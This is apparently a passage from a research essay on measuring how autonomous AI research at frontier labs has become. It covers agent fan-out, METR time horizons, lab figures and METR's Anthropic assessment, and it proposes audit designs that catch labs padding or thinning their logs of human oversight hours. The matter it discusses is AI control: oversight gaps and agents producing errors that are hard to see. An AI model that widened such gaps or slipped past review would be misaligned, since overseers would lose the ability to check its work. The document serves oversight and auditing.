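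Interventions are easy to count in a log, but they vary in length. An agent that asks ten one-minute questions takes ten minutes of someone's time. An agent that asks nothing but makes one bad assumption might need a single correction that takes five hours, yet by intervention count it would look ten times as autonomous.

The unaided success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes without intervention. It is zero here because people steered every candidate and repaired all five valid ones. It would still be zero if steering took one minute per candidate instead of 30, so gradual progress can leave it unchanged.

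Agent-workdays can even fall when models improve. If a faster model did the same work in half the running time, and people spent as long on it as before, the group's ratio of agent time to human time would fall from 2 to 1.

### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem two decades ago. In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully while nobody attends to it. They also proposed fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once:

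fan-out = (time left alone + time attended) ÷ time attended

An agent that needs 10 minutes of a person's attention after each 50 minutes of working alone has a fan-out of 60 ÷ 10 = 6, meaning that one person could in principle run six such agents.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* also described how to measure fan-out in practice, for example by giving a person more robots until the team's performance stops improving. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used a related measure, neglect tolerance, to predict both how large teams could be and how well they would perform. Real teams have ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

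The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents never need attention at the same moment. If the time alone and the time attended vary at random around their averages of 50 and 10 minutes, a standard queueing model predicts that six agents will complete about 4.8 cycles of work an hour instead of six, with one agent on average waiting for the person. Later versions of the formula allow for such waits and for the time a person needs to switch between robots. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

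For research, the bigger problem is that much of the human work comes after the agent has finished. If each cycle takes 10 minutes of supervision and another 30 minutes of checking the output, it uses 40 minutes of human time. One person can then handle one and a half cycles an hour instead of six, but a fan-out calculated only from supervision time would still be 6.

Running many agents doesn't prove that one person can supervise them properly, either. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. This is evidence of what people try, but calculating fan-out would also require knowing how much attention each agent needed and whether its work was any good. An agent that runs for eight hours after a ten-minute prompt has a fan-out of 49, even if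 everything it produces is wrong.

### Why METR's time horizon measures something else

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is expressed in the hours a task takes a person working without the AI, though people can easily mistake it for a measure of human involvement.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software and research tasks, from one-second choices to projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours altogether, and estimated the rest. Agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

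p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

No one helps the agent in these tests, and no one has to check its work, because the scoring is automatic. In a laboratory, if an agent succeeds on half its tasks, someone has to find out which ones. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours, and a person takes three hours to check each attempt at an eight-hour task. If people ask for another attempt whenever one fails, each valid result takes 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 human hours on average. Suppose a better agent then doubles the horizon to 16 hours, but each attempt at a 16-hour task takes six hours to check.

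| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Human checking per attempt | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Human hours per valid result | 6 | 12 |
| Share of unaided time | 75% | 75% |

The later agent can do much longer tasks, but people still put in three-quarters of the time they would have needed without it.

The horizon also depends on whose time the researchers measure. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A horizon based on contractors' times therefore overstates how much time an agent would save an expert who already knows the project.

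Estimates of the longest time horizons have become very uncertain. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks to test it on, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

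METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If agents improve fastest on tasks that a program can score, the time horizon could keep doubling while research that people have to judge takes as many human hours as before.

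### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has published more data on this than most laboratories. Its September 2026 figure was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. The ratio measures running time rather than output, so it doesn't show what share of the research people did. It also includes agents that other agents started.

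In OpenAI's November report, agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, eleven times an earlier level, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. The rise from 3.1 to 5.7 is only a rough indication of growth, because the two reports may not define the ratio in exactly the same way. The median researcher's daily AI use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

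OpenAI's success rates are closer to a measure of autonomy. The September rates include successes that needed human help, as over half did on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

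This is a large improvement in seven months, but human time may not have fallen nearly as fast. On the shorter tasks, the share that failed or needed help went from 77% to 54%, a drop of 30%. Suppose each task that failed or needed help took an hour of someone's time, and each unaided success took half an hour to review. A hundred tasks would have needed 88.5 human hours in March and 77 in October, or 13% less, even though the unaided success rate had doubled.

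Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, and The Rundown AI notes that this could explain part of the improvement. In the November report, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If those were the only two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift the overall rate from about 30% to 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI could measure the effect of this change by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks.

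Another limitation is that an AI classifier judged the outcomes in September, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are probably the tasks that take people longest to check, so leaving them out may make agents look more independent than they are.

OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced by phase of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August the amount of text had grown in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This suggests that people still made most of the decisions about direction. The classification doesn't measure how many hours they spent on those decisions, since a decision that takes a week of thought may need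 only a paragraph of text.

A project log that records only the researchers' own hours would miss some of the human time that agents replace. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels declined during the year, and one team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments because attendance had fallen. Agents were apparently answering questions that other staff used to answer.

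Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This shows how much respondents value agents, not how little human help the agents need.

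### Comparing laboratories

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt covered the figure in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index.

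| Laboratory | Work without much human help | What the percentage counts | Human involvement it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12% | Code changes | No steering or contribution |
| Anthropic | 26% | Work, weighted by human working time | A broad prompt, supervision and a minority of the task |
| OpenAI | 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours | Setting the task and reviewing it afterwards |

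OpenAI's percentage is nearly four times Google DeepMind's, but this ratio doesn't measure how autonomous their research is relative to each other, because the percentages cover different work. OpenAI's covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Google DeepMind's covers all code changes, including those that people wrote themselves. Anthropic's figure relies partly on ratings by Claude. Each figure may be useful for tracking one company over time if the company keeps its definition fixed.

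None of the three measures hours. At Google DeepMind, a change counts toward the 88% whether a person gave one sentence of steering or spent two days rewriting. If the typical human contribution shrank from a day to ten minutes, the percentage would not change.

### How hours per result can mislead

Counting hours avoids that problem but makes it tempting to skip review. Suppose the invented group stops reviewing its 20 candidates and declares them all to be results. It no longer finds anything to repair, so it spends only 20 hours on set-up, 20 on specifying and 10 on steering. That is 50 hours for 20 results, or 2.5 hours per result.

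| Measure | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per claimed result | 22 | 2.5 |
| Share of unaided time | 55% | 6% |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 2 | 4.4 |
| Wrong results among those claimed | 0 | 15 |

The agents are the same, but an outsider who saw only the top three rows would conclude that the group's research had become far more autonomous. Fifteen of the group's results are wrong, and the other five still need repair. Once anyone relies on these results, the 40 hours of skipped review become verification debt.

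The difficulty of the problems also matters. Suppose a laboratory's easy results take 10 human hours each and its hard ones take 40. In its first year it produces five of each. The last two rows of the table show two possible second years.

| Year | Easy results | Hard results | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 at 10 hours | 5 at 40 hours | 25 |
| Same agents, easier problems | 8 at 10 hours | 2 at 40 hours | 16 |
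| Better agents, harder problems | 2 at 5 hours | 8 at 20 hours | 17 |

In the middle row, only the choice of problems has changed. In the bottom row, agents need half as much human time on every kind of problem, but the average falls slightly less. Both shifts are likely in practice. Researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and hand over more of those, as OpenAI's researchers may have done. They also become more ambitious, as Schwartz did after his first paper.

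### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving car testing has already had a public measure of this kind. California required companies to file annual reports of disengagements, which are occasions when the automated driving failed or safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists and investors used miles per disengagement to rank the companies.

The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019. This 88-fold improvement put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, which reported one every 13,219 miles. But Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven more than 13 times as far. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's figure is roughly 8,300 to 49,000 miles, which includes Waymo's figure.

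Chance can't explain the 88-fold rise, but several factors other than better driving could explain it. Companies chose their own routes, and quiet suburban roads produce fewer takeovers than crowded city centres. Companies also had some discretion in deciding which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A test driver who waits longer before taking over improves the figure but makes the test more dangerous, much as a reviewer can lower the human hours per result by reading less.

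The reports could also leave out help from people outside the car. A remote worker who tells a stuck car which way to go doesn't necessarily switch off its automated driving, so the help may not count as a disengagement. In November 2023, the New York Times article *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race* reported that workers at the robotaxi company Cruise intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had 1.5 operations staff for each vehicle. Cruise's chief executive responded that its cars needed remote help only 2% to 4% of the time. By the fan-out formula, that would let one person look after 25 to 50 cars. The staffing figure and the chief executive's figure can both be true, since the staff also did other work and someone had to be available whenever a car got stuck. An account of the human time behind each journey would have to include that other work and the time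 spent on standby, as well as the remote help.

### A sounder design

A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by measuring a fixed set of result types at regular intervals. The types might be reproducing a published result, finding the cause of a failed training run, improving a training method, and establishing a new finding about how models behave. Each type keeps the same weight in every round, however much of it the laboratory does. In the earlier example, if easy and hard results each had a weight of one half, the average would stay at 25 hours when only the mix changed and would fall to 12.5 when the agents improved.

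Problems of the same type can still get easier from one round to the next. To prevent this, the laboratory can collect a large pool of problems at the start, keep it private and draw from it at random for each round, so that later problems are no easier on average. The laboratory will need a harder set if the agents come to solve nearly everything in the pool without help, or if someone publishes the solutions. It should then run both sets in one round to connect them. If the old problems took two human hours each in that round and the new ones took 12, the laboratory can divide later figures for the new set by six to continue the old trend.

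Every attempt has to count from the moment someone assigns the problem. Otherwise people can quietly drop attempts that go badly, or leave them "in progress" until after the report. A deadline for each problem solves this, because anything unfinished by then counts as a failure and its hours stay in the total. The staff should also have similar experience from round to round.

Auditors then check a random sample of the results blind. The design also needs a limit on escaped errors, because a group could still lower its figure by skipping review, even if the hours are divided only by the number of results that pass the audit. If the group that skipped review had its 20 candidates audited and the auditors accepted the five sound ones without repair, its figure would be 50 ÷ 5 = 10 hours, less than half of the 22 hours with review included, because the auditors would have done its review. A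 round that exceeds the limit shouldn't count towards the trend. With a limit of 5%, the laboratory needs at least 59 audited results without an error to be 95% confident that it has met the limit.

The rounds also have to be large because hours per result could appear to halve between two small rounds through luck alone. Suppose the invented group repeats its batch of 20 candidates many times, and each candidate has a 25% chance of being valid. About 44% of batches will produce either three or fewer valid findings, or seven or more. Three findings would take 34 hours each, and seven would take about 17 hours each. With 200 candidates and the same hours for each candidate, 95% of rounds would give between about 19 and 28 hours per finding.

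A round of that size would take about 1,100 human hours, or more than half of one person's working year. A large laboratory could reduce the extra hours by using work it needs to do anyway. It would draw tasks at random from those its researchers are about to start, before anyone decides whether to use an agent, and sort them into the fixed types. This would make it harder to hold difficulty constant.

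### Plotting the trend as a halving time

The most useful summary of several rounds is the halving time, which is how long it takes for human hours per result to fall by half. For two rounds,

halving time = months between rounds × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier hours ÷ later hours)

If human hours per result fall from 24 to 15 in a year, the halving time is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(24/15), or about 18 months. With more rounds, the laboratory can plot the hours on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line, which reduces the effect of any one unusual round. In this invented series, the fitted halving time is about 12 months.

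| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per valid result | 24 | 21 | 16 | 15 | 12 |

A halving time is less sensitive to incomplete records than the hours themselves. If people always forget to record a fifth of their time, the series becomes 19.2, 16.8, 12.8, 12 and 9.6, and the halving time doesn't change. The same applies if the laboratory consistently leaves out the time spent writing up. The halving time does change if the omissions grow, for example because more checking moves to outside referees, so the rules for what to record have to stay fixed.

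Outsiders can also use the halving time to compare the direction and speed of change at laboratories that use different sets of problems, although they can't compare the hours themselves. The halving time doesn't determine how low the hours should be before anyone acts.

The line may not stay straight, because different kinds of human work can fall at different rates. Suppose supervision takes 16 of the 24 hours and halves every year, while verification stays at eight hours. The total is 16 hours after one year, 12 after two and 10 after three, and it never falls below eight. Someone who saw only the first year's drop would estimate a halving time of about 20 months and expect a total of about seven hours after three years. Plotting supervision, review, verification and repair separately would reveal this eight-hour minimum much earlier.

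## Judging whether a laboratory's AI research has become autonomous

An auditor or regulator deciding whether a laboratory should slow or pause its AI research needs a threshold as well as a trend, and enough evidence to tell whether the laboratory has crossed that threshold.

### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold for autonomous AI research can depend on the pace of progress, on whether AI could replace the researchers, or on human hours per result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, uses a threshold based on pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees its models' capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.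 The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone based on whether AI could replace human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

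A threshold on human hours would be set in advance. For example, a regulator might act when human hours per valid result on a fixed set of tasks fall to a tenth of their initial level.

| Threshold | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Several years of test scores, including those of unreleased models | Separating the effect of AI from that of hiring or computing power |
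| Replaceability | Trials of AI-only and human-only teams | No company will fire its researchers to find out |
| Human hours per result | Logs, audits and comparable earlier records | People can add hours or leave them out |

A laboratory can reach the replaceability milestone while people still do much of the work. Suppose AI alone could produce 40% of a laboratory's current output, and the best human team without AI could produce 30%. The laboratory has passed the milestone, but it would still lose 60% of its output without its people.

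The milestone may also come too late to be a useful trigger. Lifland and colleagues expect a company to reach it in 2027 and want a pause or slowdown before then, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

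### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team amounted to about 2.5 full-time staff, so the assessment took roughly 1,100 human hours.

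METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable answers. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
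|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

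Outsiders can't reproduce the 1.9 figure from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the released models by themselves could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

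Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted this material because it could help other developers move faster. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

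### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its models were scoring too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests. Brinsa describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was more hesitant. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

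In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

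The answer could change depending on which earlier rate the threshold uses for comparison. Suppose a laboratory's index rises by 10 points in one year, 14 in the next and 24 in the third. Progress in the third year is twice as fast as the average of the first two, but only 1.7 times as fast as in the second. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared the latest pace with the pace over a whole earlier period, and acknowledges that progress in that period may have been unusually slow.

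The other is how much of the acceleration AI has to cause. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 1.7. Anthropic would then fall just short of a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace, but would meet one that required the pace to double with AI as the main cause. Cotra reads the policy the second way.

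A regulator should also decide beforehand how much proof to require. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so a regulator who acts only when the whole range is above two would wait, while one who acts as soon as two is a realistic possibility would have acted already, probably some months ago. Waiting for certainty is risky because the evidence takes months to collect, during which the models keep improving.

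### What records of human hours could add

METR had Anthropic's headcount figures, but these don't show how much human time each result took. An auditor who had both headcount and human time per result could separate the effect of hiring from the effect of each result needing less human time.

Suppose a laboratory used to produce 50 valid results a month from 5,000 human hours, or 100 hours per result. It now produces 120 a month from 7,500 hours, or 62.5 hours per result. At the old rate, 7,500 hours would have produced 75 results. The extra hours therefore account for 25 of the 70 additional results, and the fall in hours per result accounts for the other 45. This split is a first approximation, since new staff may be less productive than experienced ones.

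Records could also show whether AI has sped up researchers enough to produce the acceleration METR found. Cotra explains why doubling the pace of overall progress would require much more than doubling researchers' speed. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If training compute used to contribute two units of progress a year and better methods four, doubling the total from six to 12 without faster growth in compute would require ten units from better methods, 2.5 times as many as before.

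Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must become about six times as fast (2.5 squared). Cotra raises this estimate to roughly ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but considers it very uncertain. In informal polls using emoji reactions in Slack, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

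Logs would be a better check. If AI had sped up researchers' work tenfold, comparable results should take about a tenth of the human hours they took before. If an auditor found that the hours had only halved, either Cotra's model would be wrong or AI would have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

But easier problems, better staff or more computing power could also lower the human hours. To separate these causes from the effect of AI, the laboratory could give randomly chosen teams the newest model a few weeks before the others and compare their hours on similar tasks.

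One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. A log of human time could show that each experiment now takes less of it, but not whether the extra experiments led to better models. A laboratory that kept no such log before 2026 also has no baseline, and old session logs would only partly make up for that.

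### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 training experiments a month. Each takes 20 human hours and produces one unit of improvement on average. The table shows three ways AI could change the laboratory's work.

| Situation | Experiments per month | Human hours per experiment | Total human hours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
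| AI saves human time, but there are no spare chips | 100 | 5 | 500 | 100 |
| AI suggests better experiments | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 |
| AI saves human time, and the laboratory buys more chips | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 400 |

When chips are scarce, human hours per experiment fall by three-quarters but the pace of progress doesn't change. This might cross a threshold set on hours, but would not cross one set on pace. When AI suggests better experiments, the pace of progress doubles while people work as much as before. This would cross only a pace threshold, unless the laboratory measured hours per unit of improvement instead of per experiment.

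In the last row, progress is four times as fast, but total human hours haven't changed because people have put all the time they saved into more experiments. A regulator who looked only at total hours would see no sign of automation. But it would be hard to decide whether the laboratory had crossed a threshold like Anthropic's, because the speedup required both AI and the additional chips.

The measures also relate to different dangers. Faster progress gives governments and safety researchers less time to respond, whoever does the research. If people spend fewer hours on the research, fewer of them may understand it well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can grow even if people's hours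 stay the same, because agents may produce more work to check or make mistakes that are harder to see.

For these reasons, a regulator should investigate a laboratory more closely after either a sustained doubling of its research pace or a steep fall in human hours, even if the other measures haven't changed.

### How a threshold on hours could distort behaviour

A laboratory could cheaply stay above a threshold on human hours. Suppose a regulator will act if a laboratory falls below five hours per result, and its staff spend 400 hours a month on 100 results, or four hours each. The laboratory needs another 100 hours a month to reach the threshold. One full-time employee could provide them by opening each result, waiting an hour and clicking "approve".

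A laboratory that wants to look efficient has the opposite incentive. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in early November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any company in that position might want to show investors that its research needs little human time, and the easiest way to reduce that time is to check less.

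Laboratories can also manipulate other thresholds. They could delay testing a new model or choose tests on which their earlier models did well. They can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Such an update may be an improvement, but a regulator's threshold should not depend on a definition that the company can revise.

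The objection is a good reason not to use a single total. Reporting supervision separately from review and verification makes both kinds of manipulation easier to see. The figures below are invented and leave out repair.

| Account | Supervision per result | Review and verification per result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 hours | 12 hours | 22 hours |
| This year, honest | 1 hour | 12 hours | 13 hours |
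| This year, padded | 1 hour | 21 hours | 22 hours |
| This year, thinned | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |

In the padded account, the total is the same as last year's, but supervision has fallen by 90%. A regulator could therefore base the threshold on supervision alone and set a separate limit on escaped errors. Extra review would then no longer keep the laboratory above the threshold, and cutting real review would probably push it over the error limit.

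The laboratory could respond by padding supervision instead, for example by having people send agents unnecessary messages. An auditor can test for this by repeating a random sample of tasks with only the original instructions. If the agents do just as well, the later messages were unnecessary. The sample has to be fairly large because agents' results vary from run to run, and repeating large training runs would be too expensive.

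It also helps if nobody's pay or promotion depends on the logged hours. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and a laboratory should treat logged hours the same way. This removes the individual researcher's reason to misreport hours, but the company still has one.

Some of the extra review may be genuine, and a regulator might welcome it. But extensive review doesn't prove that a laboratory's agents still need people, because the laboratory may be keeping people involved by choice and could remove them at any time. The regulator has to ask both whether people are checking the work properly and what would happen if they stopped.

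### Evidence an auditor should request

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release, which CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes as patchy. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, and recommend using several together because none is reliable alone. An auditor could combine some of these measures with the records needed to account for human hours.

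| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Definitions of a valid result and of each kind of hour, with all earlier versions | Whether a change of rules improved the figures |
| Every task assigned, including failed and unfinished ones | Whether the laboratory left out attempts that went badly |
| Original session logs and a sample of full transcripts | When people intervened and how much they influenced the work |
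| Separate hours for supervision, review, verification and repair, including those of contractors | Whether work moved from one heading or group to another |
| Drafts from before and after review, plus the results of blind audits | Whether reviewers found errors and how many escaped |
| Lists of what agents may do without human approval | Whether the laboratory could have skipped the review it reports |
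| Headcount and computing power, by type of work | Other possible causes of faster progress |
| Test scores for unreleased models, with the date most staff gained access to each | Whether the pace changed before the public could see it |
| Records of who made major research decisions | Whether people still chose the direction of the research |

Chan and colleagues think a company can most easily start measuring oversight with time records, permission lists and surveys about major decisions. Linking defects to the amount of oversight each piece of work received takes the most effort, but an auditor needs that information to tell whether the time spent on oversight helped.

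Permission lists are especially useful for finding contradictions. If a laboratory reports two hours of human review for every code change, but its agents can merge changes without approval, the auditor should ask how often that happens. A company should also have to explain conflicts between its statements to different audiences, such as telling investors that its agents run research alone and telling a regulator that people direct every step.

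Interviews can reveal work that nobody logged, but the questions need careful wording because staff surveys about AI's effect are unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a more precise meaning for claims about productivity. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to lose the AI and have everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. An auditor could ask staff about that trade and then ask for examples from the past week.

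The laboratory should start keeping logs that nobody can edit later, and should do so before the regulator sets a threshold. Automatic time tracking raises privacy concerns, so auditors could see individual records in confidence and publish only team totals. Those totals would be far less useful to competitors than details of training methods, so the laboratory would have less reason to redact the totals than the evidence it withheld from METR's readers.

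Anthropic has given outsiders more access than most companies have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

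Voluntary access still leaves the auditor under pressure. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. A regulator could reduce these pressures by appointing the auditor and requiring the laboratory to show the auditor the unredacted evidence. If the laboratory withdrew a planned check, the regulator could treat that part of the case as unproven instead of leaving it out.

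### Signs of a padded or thinned account

Some signs are visible in the records before anyone repeats an experiment.

| Record | Possible padding | Possible thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | Almost the same for every result, however difficult | Too short for anyone to have read the output |
| Reviewers' corrections | Very few, even when results contain planted errors | Falling, while more errors turn up after release |
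| Session logs | Agents continue before the required approval arrives | People are active at times missing from their timesheets |
| People doing the checking | Staff without the expertise or authority to reject a result | Contractors or referees whose hours nobody counts |
| Task list | Simple tasks with unusually long reviews | Few failures, or many tasks still "in progress" |
| Timing | Hours rise when the figure nears the threshold | Hours fall just before a product launch or share sale |

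Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Review may be quick because an agent now supplies a test for every claim, and reviewers may reject nothing because the work is good. Planting errors in the work can help show whether reviewers would catch real ones. If they catch none of 30 planted errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would catch fewer than one in ten errors of the same kind, even if the laboratory has logged many hours of review.
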